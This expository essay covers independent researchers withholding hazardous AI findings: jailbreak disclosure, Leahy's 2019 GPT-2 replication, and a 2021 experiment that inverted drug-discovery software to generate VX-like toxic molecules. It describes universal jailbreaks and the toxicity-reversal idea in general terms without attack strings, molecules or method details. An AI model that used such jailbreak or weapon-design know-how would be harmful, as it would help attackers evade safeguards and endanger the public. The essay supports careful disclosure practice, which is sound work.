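# When independent researchers hold back hazardous AI findings

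## What release restraint is and what the researcher has to decide

People who study AI sometimes find a prompt, a program or an idea that could help others do harm, and have to decide whether to publish it. Release restraint is a researcher's own decision to withhold, delay, redact, limit access to or withdraw a finding because of possible harm. An independent researcher is a person or small group whose release decisions are not made by a large laboratory, company or government body. Independent researchers have to make these decisions without the review boards, lawyers and security teams that large companies have.

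An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, for example a question into an answer. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine which output it gives, and anyone who has the weights and a large enough computer can run the model themselves. A prompt is the input a user gives the model. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from giving dangerous help. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer requests its safeguards should block. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define these terms in much the same way in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

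A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request without rewriting, and a cross-model one also works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

Knowledge is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) introduced the related term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Internet forums usually shorten the term to "infohazard". Bostrom catalogued such risks but left open how common or serious they are, so calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it.

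### Three kinds of finding

What restraint can achieve depends heavily on what the researcher has found.

If a company runs its model on its own servers, it can respond to a prompt that defeats its safeguards by changing the model or its filters for every user at once. The researcher who found the prompt only has to keep quiet until it does. Computer security has worked this way for decades. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain that the practice suits software flaws so well because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates spread it.

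People disagree about how far jailbreaks share these features. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google says such fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides may be right, since blocking one prompt and its near relatives looks feasible, but removing the weakness that lets people keep finding new ones looks much harder. Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that attackers still succeeded at a high rate despite real progress by developers. A researcher who waits for a fix is therefore waiting for a partial one. The wait gets longer if the jailbreak works on several companies' models, since every affected company has to act. If people run the model from downloaded weights, waiting may be pointless,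 since nobody can force an update on those copies.

A working program or a trained model raises a harder problem. Nobody can recall it, so nearly all the restraint that matters has to come before release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe the open release of weights as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Websites that host models can take one down, and Bengio and colleagues count this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who saved a copy can go on using and sharing it. Tse and colleagues add that developers can no longer see what people do with the copies. They were writing about the most capable open models, but the same is true of a small tool on a code-sharing site, whose author might never find out that someone had misused it.

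A researcher with a hazardous AI finding often has nobody to warn. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on norms for publishing AI research, notes that a software flaw has an obvious owner, such as Microsoft or Apple, whereas realistic fake video exploits a weakness in human vision. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the way people recognise each other by voice, which engineers cannot patch.

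The last kind of finding is an idea that makes AI more capable, such as a better way to train models. There is no flaw to fix, so the worry is about who will use the idea and how soon. Bostrom uses the term "idea hazard" for a general idea that can create risk even without a detailed specification. Sometimes just showing that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, makes it more likely that someone else will succeed. Redacting the details may therefore do little good, since the one-sentence summary may be the hazardous part. Even announcing that one is holding something back gives information away, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is worth having.

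Withholding an idea may achieve more than withholding code. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a range of people could rebuild a program from a published paper, but very few outside the AI research community could have had the original insight. How long the idea stays secret then depends on other AI researchers, any of whom might soon have the same idea.

### Options between full publication and silence

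Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, wrote about machine-made audio, video, images and text, but their main point carries over. A researcher chooses what to release, when, and to whom, and "publish or don't" is a poor description of that choice. The main options, which people often combine, are these:

- A private report tells the affected developers and nobody else. Michael Fire and Lior Rokach contacted the companies behind leading chatbots about a universal jailbreak; according to the news site Futurism, some never replied and others said it fell outside their reward programmes.
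- Delay means waiting for an agreed period (an embargo) or for some event, such as a fix. Embargoes in computer security traditionally lasted a few months, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account.
- Redacted publication gives the results without the details needed to reproduce the hazard. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how easily people can manipulate AI search, reports its measurements but omits the templates for generating the manipulative content.
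- Gated access gives the full material only to applicants who pass a check. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a fake-news generator meant for studying the threat, at first had researchers email them for the larger weights.
- Staged release starts with weaker versions or smaller audiences and works up, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.
- Withdrawal takes the material down after publication, which the makers of two recognition or face-editing tools chose to do.

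A private report, then an embargo, then publication makes up what security researchers call coordinated disclosure.

A cruder measure is to publish the code but deliberately make it hard for non-experts to use, as some researchers mentioned by Ovadya and Whittlestone did. This is sensible because different parts of a release help different people. In Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis, weights matter most to people who couldn't afford to train the model, code to people who couldn't have written it, and the underlying insight to skilled people who were already close to the result. A researcher who mostly worries about pranksters can publish the paper and withhold the code, but this would do very little against a well-funded government.

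All of this takes work. Someone has to check the applicants for gated access, and Ovadya and Whittlestone describe researchers doing so through "error-prone ad-hoc Googling". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), its notice of a TIME article, that large companies increasingly restrict access to their most capable models, among them GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos. A company can assign staff to vet applicants, but a lone researcher has to do it in their own time.

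Redaction makes a result harder to check, in a field where researchers seem to do little checking anyway. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers on AI alignment (the problem of keeping AI systems' behaviour in line with human values) and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie acknowledges that ten papers and a single coder are limited evidence, but even the upper end of the error range puts the share of papers citing such a check below 28 per cent.

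Keeping quiet can also delay defences. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's example, talking about voice cloning may give fraudsters the idea, but telephone companies may not build protections until the public starts to worry. A researcher cannot easily alert the public without also alerting fraudsters.

### Deciding from outside an institution

An institution can add a review step. Under the published policy that Ovadya and Whittlestone quote, Google checks research for potential abuse before making it available. It weighs the scale of the benefit against the downside, and considers how unusual the work is and what could reduce the risk.

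The closest thing to a release rule that many outsiders encounter is a form, such as the author checklist at the end of *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a legal paper on privacy harms from AI. The checklist includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, but under the guidelines, authors need only make a "best faith effort". The question doesn't mention prompts or ideas, and someone who posts on a blog or social media never sees it. Navaie's more substantial system, with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for ruling on information hazards, is still only a proposal.

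Reporting is harder from outside as well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that drawing a company's attention to a jailbreak required personally contacting people on the right teams, and most researchers don't know any such people. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, also had the impression that a favourable response could depend on connections, and that unconnected applicants to companies' research programmes might hear nothing back. They drew this from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it is good evidence of the problems researchers met but not of how common those problems were. Connections don't remove every difficulty. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many large developers before release, and the companies still dispute how serious a finding is and set their own timetable for fixing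 it.

Researchers also face risks to themselves. Testing safeguards means asking for forbidden outputs, which breaks the companies' usage rules. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended the accounts of good-faith researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal, and that some researchers fear lawsuits. How justified that fear is depends on contracts and laws that vary by company and country. A suspension can also disrupt a researcher's other work, which may depend on the same account. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep quiet that is unrelated to protecting the public, and to an outside observer their silence looks the same as release restraint.

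Money and reputation, however, give independent researchers reasons to publish. A company employee draws a salary whether or not a particular finding is published. An independent researcher's published findings may be their main evidence of skill, and an unpublished finding is unlikely to win them a job or a grant. OpenAI and Anthropic offer rewards for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers publish on X instead.

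In return, the independent researcher is free from an employer's veto, so no manager can bury a finding to protect a product or stop a reckless post. The lack of a check on reckless posts looks more worrying, given Ovadya and Whittlestone's observation that individual researchers may lack the expertise to assess the hazards of their own work.

### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Someone who finds a dangerous prompt, deletes the file and tells nobody leaves no record. We only know about restraint when somebody talks about it, and the people who talk are probably not typical. They are more likely to have an audience, a point to make about policy, or a reason to want to look careful.

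There are hints that the unseen part is large, though nobody can say how large. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who may share findings only with close personal contacts because they lack clear guidance. Laborde, in *The Responsible Disclosure Problem in AI Safety Research*, sorts the results of about two years of jailbreaking experiments into three tiers: publishable but uninteresting, publishable only in outline, and unpublishable. Laborde thinks the real argument for safety work lies in the last tier, and once presented some of this material inside a multinational company after redacting it so heavily that it barely made sense. This is one person's account, and readers cannot inspect the evidence, but it describes first-hand what usually stays hidden. Non-disclosure agreements also keep findings out of view. Under the terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, participants in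 Anthropic's reward programme may not disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent.

The skew probably differs by kind of finding. A researcher can announce a withheld prompt without revealing much, especially after a fix, but announcing a withheld idea reveals more. People who take idea hazards seriously therefore have the strongest reason never to mention theirs, so ideas should be underrepresented among the known cases.

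It is also very hard to tell from the known cases how often restraint succeeds. Suppose a researcher says nothing and someone else finds and publishes the same thing a year later. The second person looks like the discoverer, and nobody learns that the first one's silence delayed publication by a year. Successes can also be overcounted, because a researcher can announce that they are holding back something terrible when the finding is weak, and nobody can check while they withhold it.

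## A student's copy of GPT-2, 2019

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had copied a language model that OpenAI was withholding as too risky to publish, and that he would release his copy on 1 July. A week later he announced that he wouldn't. His copy turned out to be weak, and two other students published a better one that August, so his decision almost certainly prevented no harm directly. Leahy held back because he thought researchers needed to get used to restraint before somebody built a really dangerous model.

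### OpenAI's staged release

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and the model could continue a prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. The largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but released only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's later report, listed the uses the company had in mind: fake news, impersonating people in email, and automating abusive posts on social media.

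According to CSET, many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity and making its work harder to check, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to start a norm, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that OpenAI had also let a few news outlets try a demonstration of the model it was keeping from researchers. This probably added to the suspicion of hype.

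By May OpenAI had moved from withholding the larger models to releasing them in stages. It had published the version with 124 million parameters in February, then released the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November. Larger models tend to write better, so OpenAI reasoned that it could watch what people did with each size before deciding on the next. Meanwhile, four outside research groups studied the models under agreements with the company.

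A group at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. OpenAI reported scores of 6.91 out of 10 for the full model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public, and 6.07 for the next size down. OpenAI said the small gain over the public version made it more inclined to release the full model. This comparison is a sensible way to judge the risk that readers will believe a fake article, but it is less informative about spam, because spammers care more about the cost of each message than about a fifth of a point of credibility. OpenAI released the full model even though a group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist positions.

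OpenAI also monitored online forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse, but with little technical understanding, and saw no clear sharing of malicious code. The researchers attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have drawn the attention of people it was worried about. They also acknowledged that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

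By November other developers had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

### How Leahy changed his mind

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy writes that he had taught himself machine learning in his free time and had never used a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, before the project. He estimated that the project took 200 hours and €600–800 of cloud services. The expensive part, about a week on a machine he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's, came free from a Google programme that lends computing to researchers. Google didn't require a rigorous application, and he mentions no review of what he planned to build.

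When Leahy announced his plan on 6 June, he had already posted his code, instructions for assembling the training text, and two smaller models, one of them slightly larger than anything OpenAI had released by then. He later held back only the weights of the largest model, so anyone with enough computing power could still run the same code.

He gave his reasons for release in a companion essay of about 11,000 words. He thought contact with this technology might make people better at dealing with misinformation. He was also sceptical of relying on automatic detectors, since people would then have to trust the detector instead of their own judgement. He opened the essay by asking for counterarguments and promising to change course if one convinced him, and he says he read every reply. Many, perhaps most, supported release.

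OpenAI got in touch almost immediately. Leahy spent an hour talking to Jack Clark, then its policy director, and two of GPT-2's developers, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. He learned that the company had debated the decision far more than its announcement suggested. Clark also told him about the model's possible dangers and how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy found the meeting informative and was grateful for its tone, but he still wasn't convinced that he should hold back.

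A conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, changed Leahy's mind. Leahy later described the argument roughly as follows. Someone will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and whether they handle it safely will depend on the habits researchers have formed by then. Publishing first advances careers and wins market share, so few people will delay a release if their colleagues ridicule them for it. Researchers therefore need to start respecting each other's safety concerns now, including concerns that turn out to be wrong. Publishing GPT-2 in open defiance of OpenAI would weaken that habit, even if GPT-2 was harmless.

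Leahy could accept the argument without conceding anything about GPT-2, which is probably why it persuaded him when discussion of the model's dangers had not. He said in the same post that he stood by most of his original essay.

This argument has no obvious stopping point. Taken literally, it means researchers should defer to anyone who expresses a safety concern, including a company that would rather not have competitors. One commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a version of this worry, asking whether only well-funded organisations should have the best models. A workable norm needs some threshold for which concerns deserve deference, and GPT-2 was a poor case for setting one because so many specialists thought the concern was overblown. If people practise on false alarms, they might also learn to ignore later warnings.

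On 13 June, Leahy published his reversal together with a shorter post about the quality of his model, which OpenAI had helped him measure. His *Addendum* (2019) gives the model's perplexity on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model's prediction is split between at each step, so lower is better.

| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
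|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy concluded that his model was probably less dangerous as a text generator than the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download since February. He had assumed it was as good as the original because he had used similar code and at least as much hardware. His tests had misled him because he had let training text leak into the test text and had used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand. The samples he had published came from a version only halfway through training.

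He blamed nerves, saying he "got cold feet" once he realised what he had and then acted rashly. A colleague checking the tests would probably have caught the leak before he announced anything. Instead, people spent several days debating the release of a model that was not hazardous.

He still withheld the weights. He thought someone could easily fix the faults and use his model as a head start on building a strong one. He also thought publishing it would undercut what he had just written about trust.

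### Respect or argument

LessWrong users disagreed about why Leahy had really changed his mind. One commenter thought he had done so because important people had made him feel valued. Leahy had begun his account by saying that he tended to assume the worst and had expected OpenAI to either ignore or antagonise him. The commenter guessed that if the same argument had come as abuse on an anonymous message board, Leahy would have released the model out of spite. Embarrassment was another possible motive. Leahy had written at length about his model's historical importance, the model had failed, and a principled refusal to publish was the best way left to look important.

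A defender of Leahy replied that the timing didn't fit the charge of status-seeking. If Leahy wanted attention from high-status people, he got it in his hour with OpenAI, yet he left that meeting still planning to release his copy. He had also promised to read everybody's feedback, when a few influential people would have been enough for a status-seeker, and he had given substantive answers to commenters who were merely rude. The defender, who had first thought the copy was full-strength, conceded that releasing a weak one would have brought Leahy less glory, which made refusing look relatively more attractive.

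But in a comment under his post, Leahy wrote that learning of the failure had pushed him towards release, since most of the safety worries had gone and he could simply apologise and move on. He called his decision to withhold the model "mostly symbolic", a signal of good faith for when someone did succeed.

The two sides ended up closer than they began. The sceptic clarified that respect was a precondition for Leahy's change of mind and that "probably the arguments still had to be made". The sequence of events fits this reading fairly well, since Leahy changed his mind only after respectful treatment was combined with a new argument. It isn't a clean test, because nobody tried the argument on him without the respect, the conversations came within days of each other and their effects may have added up, and nearly all the evidence is Leahy's own account.

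### The Brown replication

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy. Both had just finished master's degrees at Brown University. They and their colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that delaying a release only works if reproducing the model is hard and takes specialised knowledge. They had reproduced it with no previous experience of language models, using about $50,000 worth of computing that Google had donated through the same programme that supplied Leahy. They reasoned that a very large number of other people could do the same, so withholding the original would stop almost nobody who seriously wanted the model.

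They also argued that defenders needed the model, because large language models were the best available tools for spotting text that such models had written. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen said that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Finally, they argued that releasing the model added little danger. They told WIRED that, according to OpenAI's own figures, the version it had just released was about as good at fake news as the one it was holding back.

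Many people could copy GPT-2, as the claim about cheap copying held, but for six months everyone who did so kept the result private. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and none had published a full-size model. The restraint ended when one pair disagreed with it. Withholding is therefore fragile when many people can copy a model, which is somewhat different from being useless. And $50,000 of computing, even donated, was out of reach for the people OpenAI had seen discussing misuse on forums. The students were clearly right about well-resourced groups, and Solaiman and colleagues agreed that motivated actors could replicate the results whatever OpenAI did.

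Gokaslan and Cohen also adapted the code for Grover, a fake-news generator, and found that most of its settings needed little change. Grover's makers had restricted only the larger weights, and the two mainly needed the code.

In May, OpenAI published samples of text from all four sizes of GPT-2 so that researchers could train detectors without having the models. The samples evidently didn't give defenders everything they needed, since OpenAI cited help with detection as a reason for releasing the full weights in November. Its own detector identified about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

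Gokaslan and Cohen had first tried to consult OpenAI by writing to the GPT-2 paper's lead author, but they never heard back. A spokesperson told WIRED that the lead author "gets a lot of email" and that the policy team monitored a separate address for such discussions. A LessWrong commenter criticised Leahy for issuing a public ultimatum when he could have emailed the company privately and given it a week or so. That seems right as general advice, but Gokaslan and Cohen's private message went unanswered, while Leahy's public announcement got him a meeting. Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy without the announcement.

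Their work did turn out to be useful, though mostly through another part of the release: OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training text that they had built to train their copy. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), it was the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face from February into April 2023, peaking at about 1.2 million downloads in a month. Facebook had used it to develop a model called RoBERTa, and OpenAI built its GPT-2 detector on RoBERTa, so the dataset contributed to the defence against the model the students were copying. This is good evidence for publishing the dataset but weaker evidence for publishing the weights, which they could have kept back.

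### What the restraint protected

If Leahy's model had been as strong as he first believed, withholding it would have delayed public access to a full-size GPT-2 by just over seven weeks, from 1 July, when he planned to publish, to 22 August, when the Brown copy appeared. The value of such a delay depends on how soon others make the same discovery and how defenders use the time. In this case, defenders seem to have had little to defend against. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and The Decoder, comparing GPT-2 with later withheld models, says the feared harms never materialised. Leahy's actual model was weaker, so withholding it could have done no more than deny others a head start.

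Nobody could have kept this capability secret for long in any case. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a "GPT-2 class" model from scratch at around $20 in June 2024, against the $50,000 that Gokaslan and Cohen estimated in 2019. He doesn't say which size he means. The full version has about twelve times as many parameters as the smallest, so if he meant the smallest, training the full version on the same amount of text would have cost a few hundred dollars. The price is probably lower now.

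The remaining argument for Leahy's decision is his claim that it was valuable as practice. OpenAI made a similar claim about its staged release. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI had to create them where none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but that it might still be useful as a precedent.

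If practice works, people who later find something dangerous should hold back more often, or more competently, than they would have without the example. This is testable in principle, but nobody can observe AI research without the GPT-2 episode for comparison. The Grover team and Hugging Face quickly adopted similar caution, both holding back their largest models in May 2019. That was before Leahy's decision, so OpenAI's example may have influenced them, but his could not have.

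A more relevant case came in 2026, when Anthropic declined to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities and that Anthropic limited access to about 50 organisations. This is close to the situation the GPT-2 decisions were supposed to prepare people for, and Clark had by then moved to Anthropic. But a company whose model can break into major operating systems has strong reasons to restrict it, and would probably have done so without the GPT-2 decisions. The case is also weak evidence about independent researchers, the people Leahy's example might have influenced.

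Leahy's later conduct is hard to read as support for the norm. He co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer research group whose *GPT-Neo* project set out to build and give away a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. Conjecture, a company he founded afterwards, said that EleutherAI never had a policy of releasing everything and would not have released a model of unprecedented size. That position is defensible, but it is narrower than respecting other researchers' safety concerns, since OpenAI was keeping GPT-3's weights private too.

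The people involved no longer agree on what OpenAI was practising for. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed it to an old belief that transformative AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and had since left OpenAI, rejected this account. Nolan reports him saying that none of the caution had depended on expecting a jump, and that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons along the way, just as the company now recommended. He feared that the new account would make future concerns look alarmist unless they were backed by overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

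Clark has become more doubtful about forecasting. In reflections that Willison quotes, he wrote that people who foresee AI risks may be right about what will happen but have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. This makes the practice argument more useful to a researcher in Leahy's position, because it gives a reason to hold back without knowing whether the model is dangerous. It also increases the argument's downside, because people who hold back without knowing will often withhold things that were harmless.

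## A drug-discovery team's list of toxic molecules, 2021 to 2022

In September 2021 Sean Ekins, who runs a small American drug-discovery company, told a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons that his company's software had generated about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. The following March, he and three co-authors published a warning about it in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, leaving out the list of molecules and the details of the method. Unlike Leahy, who had withheld a working model, the chemists had only a list of predictions, and they worried most about an idea simple enough to explain in one sentence.

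### The experiment

Ekins founded Collaborations Pharmaceuticals in Raleigh, North Carolina, in 2015. The company looks for treatments for rare and neglected diseases and employs just over a dozen people, according to the local business site WRAL TechWire. Its software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them, normally giving lower scores to any it predicts will be toxic.

The invitation came from Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Every two years it holds a conference on how new science might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, and it wanted a talk on the misuse of drug-discovery software. On 27 August 2021, about two weeks before the conference, Ekins emailed his colleague Fabio Urbina to ask for examples (Ekins, 2024, *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*).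 Urbina told Chemistry World that they saw what to do within five minutes of discussing it. They would have the software seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and aim for molecules resembling VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents.

Urbina left the program running overnight. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the run took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. The output included VX and other known chemical weapons, although none of them were in the training data, and many new molecules that the software rated as more toxic than VX.

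The figure of 40,000 counts the molecules that passed a score the team had chosen, not new weapons. Urbina was alarmed by how little effort it took to generate them. He told The Verge that someone with the right programming skills could probably build something similar in a weekend from free materials. The company had not foreseen this risk, even though it was already studying how the body breaks down nerve agents, with money from a US defence agency.

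The team didn't make or test any of the molecules, or check whether anyone could make the new ones. Finding VX again suggests that the software was searching in the right area, but it doesn't show whether any particular new molecule is as poisonous as predicted, and Urbina expected some false positives. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review published in October 2026, concludes that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect a drug-design tool, which is a hazard whether or not these particular molecules are toxic. According to Ekins, the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, already cover all the compounds, so the software doesn't seem to have found a legal loophole.

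### Stopping early

The results made Ekins and Urbina uncomfortable. They wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program, and decided not to narrow the list down by computer or test anything in a laboratory. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that this was the right decision. Once they could demonstrate a potential threat, he said, "their obligation was not to push it any further."

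The team stopped before analyzing which molecules someone could actually make. That analysis would have been the best evidence of how dangerous the list was, but it would also have turned a crude list into something closer to a plan. Without it, critics could reasonably call the danger unproven. Stopping was probably still the better choice, since the team mainly wanted to tell other drug designers that their tools could generate toxic molecules, and the overnight run was enough to show that.

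### What they published and what they kept

Nobody outside the company seems to have assessed the experiment before Urbina ran it. Two outside experts joined after Ekins gave his talk, when, as he told WRAL TechWire, "you could almost hear a pin drop". Filippa Lentzos, a social scientist at King's College London who studies biological threats, and Cédric Invernizzi, an arms-control specialist at Spiez Laboratory, became co-authors. The list already existed when they joined, but they could still advise on what to publish.

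Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, says that Spiez approved the team's article before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut details from a text the team had already censored. According to the company's own account, *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, the team tried *Science* first and then went through several rounds of comments at *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Publication took five months. This was far more review than Leahy had, and most of it came from people with no stake in the company.

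The published article describes the reversal in general terms and gives the number of molecules, the running time and the nerve agent the team had aimed for. A chart compares the predicted toxicity of the new molecules with that of VX. The team showed the reviewers more details of the method but didn't publish them. It didn't release the molecules either, and although people emailed to ask for them, the company said it would never share them.

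The article says the authors could easily erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. They may have kept the molecules, since Suuberg (2022), in *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*, quotes a statement that the results were "under lock and key". Keeping a list that nobody intends to use creates a risk of theft for little obvious benefit. But deleting it would also have achieved little if Urbina was right that others could produce a similar list in a weekend.

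Although the team had controlled the article's wording closely, the journal published it early by mistake. The team had expected an embargo and a release date for the press, but learned it was out only when blogs picked it up. To make up for the error, the journal made the article free to read for a month, which presumably widened the audience further. The company also thought the article got more attention because it appeared during a war waged by a country known for using chemical weapons.

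### Whether the warning spread the idea

Urbina told The Verge that the team had gone "back and forth a bit" about publishing. They had found no discussion of this kind of misuse in the scientific literature and wanted to alert their colleagues, but they didn't want to give malicious people the idea. They published because they thought that if they could do it, some adversary was probably thinking about it already or soon would be.

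The obvious objection is that the article advertised the method. In his slides, Ekins himself credits publication with increasing engagement on dual use, but then asks, "but should it have even happened?" Redaction couldn't fully answer the objection, because anyone who read that the reversal worked had learned the main thing the team feared teaching. The emails asking for the molecules also show that the article reached at least a few people whose motives the authors couldn't know.

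The team defended its paper by saying that it had used data and software anyone could get, and had kept the details vague. Gokaslan and Cohen had similarly argued for publishing their copy of GPT-2 on the grounds that others could easily make one. The drug-discovery team used this argument only to justify publishing its warning, and still withheld its list of molecules.

Its strength depends on how obvious the idea was. Chris von Csefalvay, who writes about computational chemistry, called the experiment "trivial genius". Von Csefalvay writes in *A different shade of grey* (2022) that just about everyone in computational drug design knows they can reverse a program that avoids toxicity. Shahar Avin, who studies risk at the University of Cambridge, told Chemistry World that the experiment should be a natural test for anyone with such data, and that the drug-discovery community's shock surprised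 him more than the finding.

Yet Ekins and Urbina were specialists and had never thought of it, because drug designers spend their careers trying to avoid poisons. Someone who wants to poison people seems much more likely to ask whether the software can help. If so, the article mostly told drug designers something that such people could have worked out for themselves, and the added risk was small. This is a guess, though, since nobody can survey would-be poisoners about what they knew in 2021.

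The case for withholding the molecules is simpler. The list would be most useful to someone who could make dangerous chemicals but couldn't program, and there may not be many such people. But readers could understand the warning without seeing any of the new molecules, so withholding the list had almost no downside.

### From a design to a weapon

Other critics thought the paper overstated the danger. Von Csefalvay accepted that the software could propose toxic molecules but thought it very unlikely that one would ever become a practical threat. He wrote that no model at the time could reliably predict whether anyone could make a given molecule at a reasonable cost, and that many promising drug candidates fail at that point. A weapon also has to meet many requirements besides toxicity, and states that want nerve agents already have ones that are lethal enough. He added that determined, well-funded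 groups had been able to use such methods for a long time, apparently with few results.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist who writes about scientific ethics, said in Chemistry World that he doubted compounds more toxic than existing weapons would make any qualitative difference, given how toxic those weapons already are. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* compares the practical difficulty of making weapons with that of drug development, where obstacles such as manufacturing and the supply of raw materials help explain why AI alone hadn't produced miracle cures.

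The authors conceded much of this. Urbina told The Verge that he didn't expect AI-driven chemical warfare any time soon, that making a designed molecule was a further barrier, and that regulators watch many of the ingredients. When commentators asked what the experiment was worth if the team had made nothing, the company replied in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that finding VX again was validation enough, and a good place to stop. That is a fair answer to doubts about whether the software works, but it doesn't address Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's doubt about whether a working design tool would bring anybody closer to a weapon. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins University, responded to that doubt more directly, telling Scientific American that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed the process up.

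Past plots suggest that lone attackers choose weapons they can get over more lethal ones. Jogalekar (2025), in *The Sarin shortcut*, writes that police have uncovered more than a dozen plots to make and use ricin, a crude poison from castor beans, and knows of no publicly documented amateur equivalent with sarin, a nerve agent. A list of molecules deadlier than VX would therefore not have given these attackers what they lacked. Jogalekar still thinks that AI makes nerve-agent attacks "marginally but consequentially" more probable, partly because it could help with making the agent as well as designing it. The critics had said that making the agent was the step that would stop people, and the 2021 experiment didn't examine whether AI could help with it.

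The two sides disagreed most sharply about regulation. The team suggested waiting lists for sensitive models, access through an interface that the owner can monitor, a hotline to the authorities, and better ethical training. Von Csefalvay replied that none of this would stop a well-funded adversary, and that headlines about killer molecules might lead to rules that hampered research without making anyone safer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thought such rules could be premature. The critics have a point about the strongest adversaries, who can build their own tools. People who can't build the tools mostly can't make the molecules either. Access controls would therefore mainly be useful against people who could make the molecules but not build the tools, and the experiment did not show how many such people there are.

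### What followed

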